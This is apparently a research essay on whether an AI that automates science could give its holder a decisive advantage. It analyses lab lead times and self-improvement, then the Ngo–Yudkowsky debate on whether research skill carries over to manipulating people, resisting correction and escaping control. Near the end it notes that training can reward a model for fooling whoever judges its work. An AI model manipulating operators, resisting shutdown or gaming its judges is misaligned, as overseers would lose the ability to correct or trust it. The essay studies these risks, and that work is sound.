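Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a group of humans to use it to take charge of the world. One reason is that people are averse to risk. A commenter gives the example of the United States being offered a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. The United States would probably have declined, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might accept. Another reason is that a human group has to worry that some of its members will refuse to go along.

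### The argument and three systems to test it on

The argument that an inventive AI would give its holder a decisive advantage needs four premises:

1. The AI produces new theorems, algorithms and strategies in many fields.
2. These turn into working technology.
3. This happens much faster than rivals can match.
4. The holder can use the resulting lead before others respond.

Karnofsky's term for AI that would satisfy the first two is PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, including choosing problems, designing experiments and building what comes out of them, as well as having ideas. He thinks such AI could arrive this century and bring about a deeply unfamiliar future much sooner than most people imagine. PASTA could also improve itself, since AI is a technology.

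PASTA doesn't guarantee that the other two premises hold. If ten rival companies had it at the same time, the world might change enormously without any of them dominating the rest. Karnofsky also doesn't think an AI takeover would require brilliant inventions. He suggests that AIs with roughly human abilities could become numerous enough, and control enough resources, to defeat humanity.

Three imagined systems show where the argument is strong and where it is weak. The first is a pure mathematician that proves deep theorems but designs nothing. Most of its theorems would have no use at first, and finding one might take decades. One exception would be a fast way to factor very large numbers. Much of the internet's encryption is safe only because nobody knows such a method, so the system's owner could almost immediately read secrets and steal money, until people changed to other kinds of encryption.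 That would be an alarming military edge, but it is hard to see how it would lead to world domination. A monopoly on mathematical ability also looks unlikely, given that two companies reached the same standard at the same Olympiad.

An AI that designs algorithms is more worrying, because software needs no factory and its discoveries can be in use on the day it makes them. It can also improve the training of AI, which would let it help build a successor with skills in other fields, so it doesn't have to start with the breadth that the first premise requires. However, its discoveries are easy to copy, because a great improvement to an algorithm may fit on a single page.

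A general strategist would advise a company, an army or a political movement. Of the three kinds of AI, it would be the best at using a lead, because it would know what to hide, when to act and how to keep its opponents divided. But it would produce plans rather than technology, and people or machines would have to carry them out. It may also be the hardest to train, because wars and elections are rare and their results are hard to trace to any one decision, whereas a computer can check a proof in seconds.

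None of these systems satisfies all four premises at the start. One owner who has both an algorithm-designing AI and a general strategist AI might come close, which matters for companies that plan to run many narrow AIs.

### Getting from ideas to working technology

AI has had its best chance to turn ideas into products quickly in software, but so far most of the gain has been lost before it reaches the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who did not. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

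The developers didn't release nearly that much more software. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that they started about 50% more projects and made about 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. This is because people still had to review the changes, test the product and work out what users wanted.

Demirer and colleagues put a number on this. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort is 0.25. This measures how easily one can take the place of the other, and a value well below 1 means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In the standard formula that economists use, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output

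*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

With *A* and *H* both at 1, *Y* is 1. If *A* rises to 10 and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises only to about 1.26, and no amount of further AI effort raises it noticeably. The example assumes equal weights, but other weights would also give a ceiling.

These results count against the second premise for AI that leaves part of the work to people, but not for PASTA, which by definition would do the reviewing and testing as well. An inventor that wants power may also not need customers. Downloads depend on how much attention the public has to spare, but a company can benefit from a better method of training AI without ever selling it.

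Physical technology is slower still. A drug trial has to last long enough for side effects to appear, and a new chip needs a factory that takes years to build. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a chemist would still have to wait for the reaction to finish. Defenders of the argument can reply that much of the waiting is avoidable, because a better scientist needs fewer experiments, can run them side by side, and can replace some with simulations. That reply is strongest where the theory is good, as in much of electronics, and weakest in medicine, where nobody can yet simulate a whole patient. Yudkowsky's nanomachines would not need factories because they would build copies of themselves, but somebody would first have to make a working one.

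### How far ahead anyone is

In a guest section of the 2014 summary, Christiano argues against the third premise on the grounds that a small group with better technology will normally still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. He adds that even then the team would have only a modest share of the world's output, and that with a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

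A richer organisation would need a smaller jump. By the same calculation, a company with $100 billion to spend would need to become 100 times as productive. One commenter objects that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can steal, or stop its opponents from working together. Christiano answers that AI looks better suited to production than to war. He thinks a company that dominated the economy would be more likely to have its property seized than to seize anyone else's. But he accepts that a very fast change in capability could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

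The size of the jump needed also depends on how close the rivals are. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The gaps in AI are now at the short end of that range. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. It separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

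The top position changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch's Jaeho Lee counted 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with leaders staying on top for a median of about seven weeks.

These figures make a lasting monopoly on AI ability look unlikely at present. But they may understate the leads that matter most, because the index covers only models that outsiders can test. A company whose model sped up its own research might keep that model private for months. Developers can also prepare a model for well-known tests, so a follower may catch up on the index before it catches up on anything else.

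### What four months could be worth

Even a short lead might be valuable if research became much faster. Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and its newest AI lets it do research at ten times the normal pace. By the time the rival builds the same AI four months later, the leader has done 40 months of research at the normal pace, which is slightly longer than the time from GPT-4, in March 2023, to GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A lead of seven weeks would put the leader about 16 months ahead by the same measure.

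This calculation assumes that the pace rises to ten times normal all at once and in every part of the work. It also assumes that the rival gets no help from its own weaker AI and learns nothing from the leader. A rival already working at five times the normal pace would cover the four months' worth of research in a little over three weeks, and by then the leader would be only eight months of ordinary progress ahead. If the leader's discoveries always leaked within a month, the rival would never be more than ten months of ordinary progress behind.

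Experiments can shrink the lead just as much. If they take up a share *f* of research time, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast but can't speed them up, the whole process becomes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/10) times as fast.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Research speed | Ordinary progress in four months |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 times normal | 40 months |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 21 months |
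| 20% | 3.6 times | 14 months |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 7 months |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 5 months |

If experiments take up half the time, even infinitely fast thinking could at most double the pace, so four months would produce what normally takes eight. The algorithm designer is near the top of the table if it can test its ideas quickly, and a system that invented drugs would be near the bottom.

Once the rival has the same AI, it too works at ten times the normal pace, and it stays four months behind by the calendar. Bostrom worries that the leader will have advanced in the meantime, and that if the pace keeps rising, a project that started just behind may be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on whether each speedup in research leads to another.

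### Whether progress in AI feeds itself

Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computers, more capable AI does more research, and that research finds better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this loop would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps improving at an increasing rate with no growth in computing power or the number of human researchers.

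AI has to do more than take part in its own improvement, because good ideas tend to become harder to find. The test is what happens to a 1% improvement in algorithms after it has gone round the loop. If it leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, progress speeds up. If it leads to less, progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers. The authors multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

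The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last quantity is about 6.5, which means that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points. The gain in research per index point therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

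Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

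This is a rough estimate that could be wrong in either direction. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and each point seems to be worth more than it used to be. The authors conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but don't rule out that it will soon.

By the same figures, if each point makes research 9% more productive, today's 8-point gap between the best closed and open models would, compounded, make research about twice as productive. At 15% a point, research would be about three times as productive. An 8-point lead would bring the tenfold pace in the example only if each point added about 33%.

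A loop that passed the threshold could also stall. AI might speed up only some of the work, such as making code run more efficiently. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, and after that the other parts of the work limit progress. Experiments are another limit, since in AI research they mostly need computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. A company might therefore progress rapidly for a while and then slow down while its rivals caught up.

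The authors also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow areas where computers can check the results, such as software and mathematics. They imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier subjects progress slowly. This would count against the first premise, which needs discoveries in many fields, but it would be little reassurance if one narrow area were enough for a decisive advantage. The authors warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power, and that a sudden rise in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

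### Using the lead before others respond

A company with 40 months of extra progress would still have to turn it into a decisive advantage. A commenter on the summary describes a hedge fund that secretly builds an AI with superhuman skill at trading, breaking into computers and reading business documents. Competitors would soon notice the profits, and investigators would find that the fund had broken the law long before the AI had learned to influence politicians or defend itself against being switched off. This outcome depends on the AI learning the conspicuous skills first. An AI that was already good at general strategy might advise the fund to make less money to avoid being noticed.

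Owners may have better reasons to sell an invention than to hoard it. KatjaGrace gives the example of writing. Because writing speeds up so much other thinking, its inventor might have thought that keeping it secret was a good way to gain power, but that would have been a mistake. Most technologies are worth more when many people use them. This is less clear for an AI that does research, since its owner can run thousands of copies and get much of the benefit without selling it to anyone.

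Secrets also leak, because employees change jobs and a spy may need only a thumb drive. Bostrom argues that even a rival who was watching closely might take months to change its approach. When one commenter asks why the rival wouldn't simply run the leader's code, another answers that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. A stolen model is worth more than a stolen idea, because the thief gets the ability as soon as it has enough computers to run the model.

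Governments that expected rapid progress might also monitor the leading projects or take them over. Bostrom thinks it would be easy to keep track of very large projects but hard to find small ones designed to be secret from the start. At present the most capable systems need a great deal of computing power, which makes them easier to find. A government that seized the leading project would prevent its owners from gaining a decisive advantage, but it might gain one itself. Christiano expected the world to be much better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. By his reasoning, a decisive advantage is more likely if the world is less prepared than that.

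### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that the ability to invent across many fields could come from a collection of systems rather than a single mind. He starts from how people build AI now, by developing systems that perform particular tasks. Language translation is his example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe. Developing new services is also a task, so AI could automate that too. The result would be what he calls *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that can together do anything, including develop new services. Agents with goals of their own would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

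In this model, AI can improve AI without any system rewriting itself. One service might propose a new training method and another might test it, while people choose what to build. Designing a complicated machine would break down into smaller tasks, none of which requires a system whose goal is to build the machine. Drexler also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. If he is right, the world could have all the inventions expected from PASTA without an AI in a position to use them for itself.

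That is a good reply to anyone who assumes that great ability has to belong to one agent, but it is less persuasive as a prediction. Companies may find that a system that plans and acts for days without supervision is cheaper than a collection of services that frequently needs human direction. The autonomous coding agents that Demirer and colleagues studied are a step toward such a system. Drexler himself warns that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build and empower bad actors.

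His model also offers much less protection against a human who controls the services. A company that owned every service could ask one for a weapon design, another for a way into its rivals' computers and a third for a plan, and none of them would need aims of its own. The company would still have to move faster than its rivals and act before they responded, but it wouldn't need an AI agent for that. Dividing the work among services can keep each one narrow enough to count as limited AI, but stopping anyone from using them together would require controlling who has access to the whole collection.

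## Why skill at research may bring skill at gaining power

Drexler's services can stay narrow only if developers know how to make a system excellent at one kind of work without making it good at others. In a September 2021 dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether training will allow this. Yudkowsky argued that doing hard research and gaining power draw on the same underlying skill, so an AI that learns to do one will tend to be capable of the other.

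The skill is a kind of search. Someone who wants a result considers possible actions, predicts the result of each, and picks one that would achieve what they want. If *a* is an action, *f*(*a*) is its result and *s* scores each result, the problem is to find an *a* that makes *s*(*f*(*a*)) high.

Designing an experiment is a problem of this type. Suppose a language model gives a false answer, and researchers think it equally likely that the model is lying or mistaken. If a test is positive 60% of the time in either case, its result would not change their estimate. If it is positive 90% of the time when the model is lying and 10% of the time when it is mistaken, a positive result would make them 90% sure that the model is lying. Here *a* is the test, *f*(*a*) is what it would show under each explanation, and *s* is how well it distinguishes the two explanations.

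Now let *a* be an email to an official, *f*(*a*) what the official does after reading it, and *s* the amount of computing power the sender ends up with. The subject has changed but the procedure hasn't. Yudkowsky's argument is that an AI that becomes good enough at the procedure will be good at it on both subjects. It has four premises:

1. Hard research requires searching for actions that lead to a wanted result.
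2. A search strong enough for hard research works on almost any subject, including how to get past people who object.
3. The training methods that developers will use first produce this general search, and not a separate skill for each subject.
4. They produce it by the time an AI is good enough to be useful for alignment research.

If all four are true, the first AI that is useful for alignment research will also be able to plan against opposition.

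### Understanding without pursuing goals

Ngo doubts that research needs as much of this search as Yudkowsky thinks. He finds it plausible that people will build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less *agentic*, by which he roughly means that they lack large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time. His evidence was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but wasn't very agentic. He says he would have been much less optimistic if developers had needed to train language models to act in complicated environments before the models could reason.

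He also mentions the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects, which does something impressive without choosing any actions. Yudkowsky agrees, but points out that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. A cat also needs parts that find the movements that will catch a mouse. Yudkowsky thinks GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and that this kind of learning won't scale up to general intelligence.

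Yudkowsky's case is stronger for experimental science than for mathematics, where he concedes that a shallow system might find a difficult proof. A scientist has to come up with hypotheses about the real world and then look for an experiment that would distinguish between them. Ngo suggests an AI that only studies a file of results from a particle accelerator. Yudkowsky accepts that this might be less dangerous than an AI that intervenes in the world, but he can't see how anyone would use it to save the world.

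That reply doesn't work well against a plan that only needs an AI to contribute to alignment research. Finding patterns in other people's results is a real part of that research, and an AI that did it well could save a safety team a lot of time. An AI that designs and runs its own experiments is different because it has to choose actions for their effects.

Ngo thinks this ability comes in degrees, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky answers that the amount matters less than the machinery behind it. He says that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine would be about as hopeless as asking for millions, because they had no way to make any. The comparison holds only if an AI either has the machinery for planning or lacks it. Ngo thinks an AI might have a shallow version that works for some tasks but not others, depending on what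 developers trained it on.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky thinks an AI can go through its whole training without ever planning against a person and still be very close to being able to do so. He illustrates this with a system that drives cars. It would be very hard to build one that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. Developers might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it could probably drive them even if it had never seen one.

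Yudkowsky draws some support from an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific subjects. Yudkowsky argued that people can design cars even though their brains have regions for vision and for coordinating movement but none for designing cars. GPT-3 then generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued. Ngo agrees that GPT-3 favours Yudkowsky over Hanson, but he thinks it counts against tying reasoning to goals, because it had plenty of reasoning ability but was not very goal-directed.

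The car example makes the conclusion look easier than it is, because everyone knows that paint has no effect on steering. People disagree about whether designing experiments and manipulating officials are as similar as driving two cars of different colors. They could be more like driving a car and flying a helicopter. In the notation above, an AI might be able to apply its search to a new subject but lack *f*, the knowledge of what leads to what, for that subject. It could know precisely how a neural network responds to training but have little idea how an official responds to an email, and then its plans for the official would fail.

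Yudkowsky could reply that an AI can pick up *f* elsewhere. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a later exchange, discusses a scenario in which an AI learns to plan by playing video games and learns about people by predicting text they wrote. When it notices that people affect whether it succeeds at its real-world tasks, it starts to take them into account in its plans. Yudkowsky sees this as a natural extension of planning around the enemies in a Super Mario game, except that people are much more complicated. The scenario requires the two kinds of training to combine, and present language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing.

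Yudkowsky also thinks the two skills seem so different because people don't know what goes on in a mind that proves a theorem, so they imagine that its abilities are more separate than they are. If they knew how humans prove theorems by reusing the reasoning that once served for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other humans, they would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems would carry over to making handaxes and manipulating people. In his view, people who don't know what two skills share will therefore overestimate how far an AI can go with one before it gets the other.

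Ngo replies that ignorance can also mislead people in the opposite direction, because they tend to lump different human abilities together when nobody knows the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agrees, adding that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that any mind able to see could also hear. That concession weakens the charge considerably. Ignorance is a reason to be unsure how separable the skills are, but it favours Yudkowsky's answer only if there is independent reason to think they share a great deal.

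Yudkowsky believes he has such a reason but has found it very hard to convey, and he suspects that people would need something like homework exercises to see it. Ngo asked for impressive predictions made in advance, to help him tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that this is the wrong test. He said his idea is more like probability theory, which nobody judges by such predictions, than like Newton's theory of gravity, which could predict an unknown planet. He said the proper question is how anyone knows that real systems end up close to the abstraction. For AI, whether they do depends largely on training.

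### What training selects for

Skills that go together in humans may do so because of how humans evolved. Natural selection favored skill at surviving, gathering resources, fighting and rising in a tribe, but hardly favored skill at science. Ngo concludes that it should be significantly easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. He gives a later version of the argument in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), where he says that AIs will eventually surpass people at everything, but hopes they will do so first at the most useful and least worrying things.

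Ngo gives another reason to expect AIs to differ from people. Children inherit their parents' genes but not their knowledge, so every generation has to learn about the world from scratch. This favoured brains that could cope with unfamiliar tasks, and Ngo thinks it made humans more agentic. A neural network keeps what it has learned and can pass it all on to every copy.

Ngo develops the point by comparing humans with chimpanzees. He doubts that humans acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking, because the two species have such similar brains and diverged so recently. He attributes the difference between them to humans' bigger brains, a number of small changes that help children learn from other people, and a rich culture to learn from. On this view, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence, but nothing ever directed it towards science. Ngo claims that a species no more intelligent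 than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as they are to physical survival, would do research better than humans. He also claims that an AI trained only to answer questions, even if it did so as well as a person, might find acting in the world nearly as hard as chimpanzees find science.

Beth Barnes, another participant in the discussions, objected that predicting the world and influencing it seem much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science are. Her objection is a good one, because an AI that can predict how an official would respond to each of ten emails only has to compare the predictions to find the most persuasive one.

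Yudkowsky accepts the literal claim that it is easier to build an AI with Einstein-level skill at science than one with Einstein-level skill at conquest, but he thinks people will overestimate how much easier. He too appeals to evolution. Our ancestors had more children because they made good handaxes and outwitted their rivals, and the genes that helped them do so also made nuclear physics possible. When Ngo suggests comparing the extra reward an AI doing engineering would get from modelling people with the extra reward it would get from becoming a better engineer, Yudkowsky answers that our ancestors were never rewarded for building reactors either.

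Human evolution shows that selection for one set of tasks can produce great ability at very different ones. But humans were selected for competition and became good at science, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depends on skill at science bringing skill at competition. His own account of human evolution gives some reason to think that the direction matters. He suggests that people had to model others to outwit them, that they could then model themselves in the same way, and that this made their intelligence much more general. An AI that learned only science would skip that stage, though a language model doesn't skip it entirely, because it gets a lot of practice at predicting what people will write.

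Yudkowsky argues that training links skill at research to skill at gaining power by default. Hard problems contain many smaller problems, and an optimisation process is likely to find a set of patterns that helps with all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. He thinks the link could be broken, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. Developers might learn how to break the link, but he doubts that they will learn in time.

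### How early the link appears

Ngo agrees with much of this about extremely capable systems. He told Filan that an obedient AI must be able to break a goal into intermediate steps and find ways to achieve each one, but that an aligned AI must also make an exception for people, by not treating their beliefs and choices as more things to arrange. He said this exception becomes less natural as the AI gets more capable. But he doubts that the traits are so closely linked in an AI that is only somewhat better than humans, which he thinks is the kind that matters for alignment research.

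For example, developers might train an AI to do experiments that last a few hours or days. It might understand the results very well but forget what it was doing during a month-long task, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky calls such limits an obvious precaution but doesn't trust them to hold. He recalls a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle passages of about 4,000.

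Yudkowsky also accepts that the danger depends on how capable the AI is. He usually considers the gap between a village idiot and Einstein tiny on the scale of possible minds, but he thinks it matters here. He thinks an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were at the village idiot's level, but he is more worried about one at Einstein's level. He gives the example of John von Neumann, who did great work in mathematics and science but also formed opinions about politics and helped develop the theory of rational choice. Ngo could fairly answer that von Neumann had a human brain, with the drives that evolution gave it.

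Filan argued that an AI doing good safety research has to reason well about means and ends, and has to know enough about people to tell what counts as safe. Those two abilities might already be enough for it to think about manipulating people. Ngo agreed that this is a reason not to tell an AI to solve alignment and then simply accept its answer. He hoped people could reduce the danger by understanding the systems better or supervising them more closely.

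If generality is all or nothing, there may be no intermediate AI for people to supervise. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, defends the all-or-nothing view by comparing general intelligence to a property of computers. A machine either can run any program, given enough time and memory, or it can't. Ruthenis thinks that a mind, likewise, either can build new concepts for whatever it meets, and then build further concepts out of those, or it can't. One piece of evidence is that people seem able to understand the behaviour of every other animal. Nobody has seen an octopus, for example, repeatedly succeed by a method that humans can't follow.

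If Ruthenis is right that original research requires this property, any AI below the threshold would be useless for such research, and any AI above it could think about every subject, including how to escape human control. But an AI could be able to think about a subject without being good at it. By Ruthenis's account, nearly all humans are above the threshold, and they can't take over the world. Ruthenis attributes this to the limits of the human brain and sees no reason for an AI to stop at the same point.

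One critic observes that very simple machines can run any program, so AI may have passed the equivalent threshold for generality long ago without anyone noticing. The critic adds that logic, planning and language all once seemed to need a core of generality, but engineers produced them without it. Another critic accepts that generality may be all or nothing but expects the abilities behind it to grow steadily. This critic adds that the jump might end below human level, which would let people study a weak general AI and correct their mistakes.

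Ruthenis answers that people wouldn't recognise it. One could give an AI all the science known up to a certain date and ask it to make later discoveries. If those discoveries came soon after that date, the AI might make them by combining existing ideas. If they came eighty years later, only a genius could make them, and an AI that capable would already be dangerous. Ruthenis accepts that some interval in between might work but doubts that anyone could identify it. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs to certify that an AI is below the threshold. It matters less if there is no sharp threshold, because developers could then learn something about the next model from each one they build.

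### Dangerous abilities, dangerous goals and dangerous plans

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarized the dialogue for his newsletter and sent a draft to both men. According to the draft, Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to destroy the world or carry out a pivotal act has to produce plans with enormous effects, and that the simplest way to produce them is to search for actions based on their consequences. In this account, developers select AIs for impressive results, which doesn't determine what the plans aim at, and surviving and gaining power are useful for most aims. None of the proposed remedies seems to prevent this.

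Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call this his main argument, since he had shaped it to answer Ngo's questions, and in the version published in January, Shah (2022) calls it only Yudkowsky's argument in that dialogue. Yudkowsky also rejected a line in the draft that treated a narrow AI that does better alignment research than humans as somewhat plausible. He compared asking for such an AI to asking for water that isn't wet. In his view, the AI would be dangerous because the work is so powerful, however the AI does it.

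Shah agreed that this kind of planning is frightening, but he had three reasons to be more hopeful. Many precautions that don't solve the problem still raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. Planning is dangerous only if it serves a bad aim, and he thought there was a real chance that AIs would have good enough aims without much work. He also expected some agreement not to do the riskiest things.

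These exchanges conflate three conclusions about a research AI: that it has dangerous abilities, that it has dangerous goals, and that the plans it writes are dangerous no matter who carries them out.

The conclusion about abilities depends on all four premises, but not on what the AI wants. An AI with no goals of its own could still plan an attack for an owner who asked for one. Shah's draft suggested that narrow AI couldn't destroy the world because people wouldn't carry out its plans, but Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems in ways that could destroy it.

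Showing that the AI has dangerous goals also requires showing that training gives it aims its developers didn't intend. The search argument doesn't show this, because a search can use any score *s*. Ngo thinks obedience could be as natural a goal for an AI as making paperclips, if enough of its training rewards obedience. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection very strongly favored humans who passed on their genes, but gave them other desires that tended to have that effect. Ngo points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them want it directly. An AI that has read a great deal of human writing probably has a concept of obedience, which weakens the comparison with evolution.

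Strong planning still makes it harder to get an AI to accept correction. Soares compares a plan that works to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target through fog and around mirrors, and so must keep correcting its course. An attempt to switch the AI off or change its aim is one more thing that knocks the beam off course. Developers want the AI to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to stop or redirect it. Shah suggested that an AI might learn the right behaviour from safe examples and apply it to dangerous tasks. Yudkowsky replied that he expected its skill at planning to carry over to those tasks, but not its willingness to be corrected.

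The conclusion about plans holds whatever the nature of the AI. Soares imagines a plan for founding a company, one that would make anyone who followed it rich in almost any circumstances. To work so reliably, the plan would have to include ways of dealing with every competitor, perhaps by finding their psychological weak points. It would be alarming even if it came from a time machine instead of an AI. Ngo had proposed an AI that only plans for hypothetical situations, and Yudkowsky agreed that this could be noticeably less dangerous. But if anyone entered the real situation as a hypothetical, the AI would be planning for the real world.

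Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators is lethal. He said that a safe AI would have to spend so little of its thinking on this that it never finished the thought.

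| Conclusion about a research AI | What it requires | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It has dangerous abilities | All four premises | Training that keeps the skills apart, at least up to the level that useful research needs |
| It has dangerous goals | A further premise that training gives it aims its developers did not intend | Training that reliably makes it obedient |
| Its plans are dangerous whoever carries them out | The premise that research is search, and a task so demanding that only a very powerful plan will do, which people cannot check | Tasks that need only small steps, which people can check one at a time |

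The conclusion about plans is the one least likely to hold for limited AI. An AI can propose next week's experiment without planning the course of history, and researchers can decide what to do after they see the result. Soares anticipates this objection and says that if people and an AI keep revising their plans together, the whole arrangement is still a plan of the dangerous kind, insofar as it works. But a successful human research institute would also fit that description, so the description doesn't show that every such arrangement is unsafe.

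Yudkowsky also asked Shah what an AI narrow enough to be safe could do for alignment. Shah suggested that it could label the patterns inside a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that these were more ways to translate a network that nobody can read, and that better evidence that an AI was planning to kill people wouldn't tell anyone how to make it stop. Shah pointed out that developers could also train a model on the inputs that made it misbehave. Yudkowsky didn't object that these tasks would be dangerous, so the disagreement about them is mainly over whether the help would be enough.

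### Training on long tasks since 2021

When Ngo and Yudkowsky spoke, the leading language models had learned almost entirely by predicting text. Developers now add a great deal of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI used it to train o1, a model released in 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Companies have since extended it to long tasks on a computer. For example, a model may have to repair a large program by reading files, running commands, finding out why any failed and trying something else until the program passes its tests.

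Training a model on thousands of tasks in which it practises getting around obstacles is much closer to the search that Yudkowsky described than GPT-3's training was. GPT-3 was good evidence in 2021 that a system could reason without pursuing anything, but it is poor evidence about a model trained this way. This training also weakens Ngo's suggestion that an AI might lose track of what it was doing because nobody had trained it for long tasks. Developers could have chosen not to train models for long tasks, but customers will pay for models that can do them.

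Ngo had partly allowed for this in his written case. He distinguished models that learn from existing text and other data, models rewarded for *bounded tasks*, and models rewarded for pursuing long-term goals in rich environments. He mostly feared catastrophe from the third kind of training, which he expected to be a long way off because feedback from the real world is slow and rich artificial environments would be hard to build. Yudkowsky agreed that bounded tasks could make a difference, but he didn't think that building environments would hold anyone up much, since setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

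Repairing a program is still a bounded task, since it ends when the tests pass. But as companies lengthen the tasks, the difference between a bounded task and a long-term goal shrinks. An AI that spends weeks on a research project has to protect its progress, obtain computing time and deal with people who want to use the same machines. Developers have also proved able to build large numbers of software environments, which supports Yudkowsky on that point.

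His own forecasts have a mixed record. He suspected in 2021 that adding more layers to models like GPT-3 wouldn't be enough for AGI, and that the dangerous system would be one that people could make more powerful by turning up a setting, such as how far ahead it searches. Reasoning models do have such a setting, since they often do better when they think for longer. But they are still language models, and he had expected AGI to come from something rather different. Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research while remaining far less general than people had thought necessary. Progress in mathematics and software since then fits Ngo's forecast reasonably well, though it can't show what would happen at higher levels of ability.

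Rogero and Greenblatt disagreed in 2025 about an AI's goals, not about search. The 2026 exchange between lc and Habryka bears more directly on whether skill at research brings skill at gaining power. If Habryka is right that training on mathematics alone would soon stall, companies probably need to train a model on varied tasks to make it good at anything difficult. The best research models will then have practised many other things too, including skills useful for gaining power.

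Ngo hoped that an engineering AI would earn much less reward by modelling people than by becoming a better engineer. That is now in doubt, because when a person or another AI model marks the work, the model being trained can also earn reward by learning what the marker fails to notice. Automatic tests remove some of that incentive, because a program either passes them or fails. Much of alignment research has no such test, so a person or a model has to judge the result, and training an AI to do that research will reward it for convincing the judge.

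## Whether abilities rise together, and whether they can be separated

If research and gaining power draw on much the same skill, AI models that are good at one should be good at the other. Nobody has a test of skill at gaining power, but researchers have published thousands of test scores in mathematics, programming, science questions and, more recently, breaking into computers. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. This gives Yudkowsky's view some support, but abilities can also rise together for reasons that wouldn't stop a developer from separating them.

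### Extracting a general capability factor

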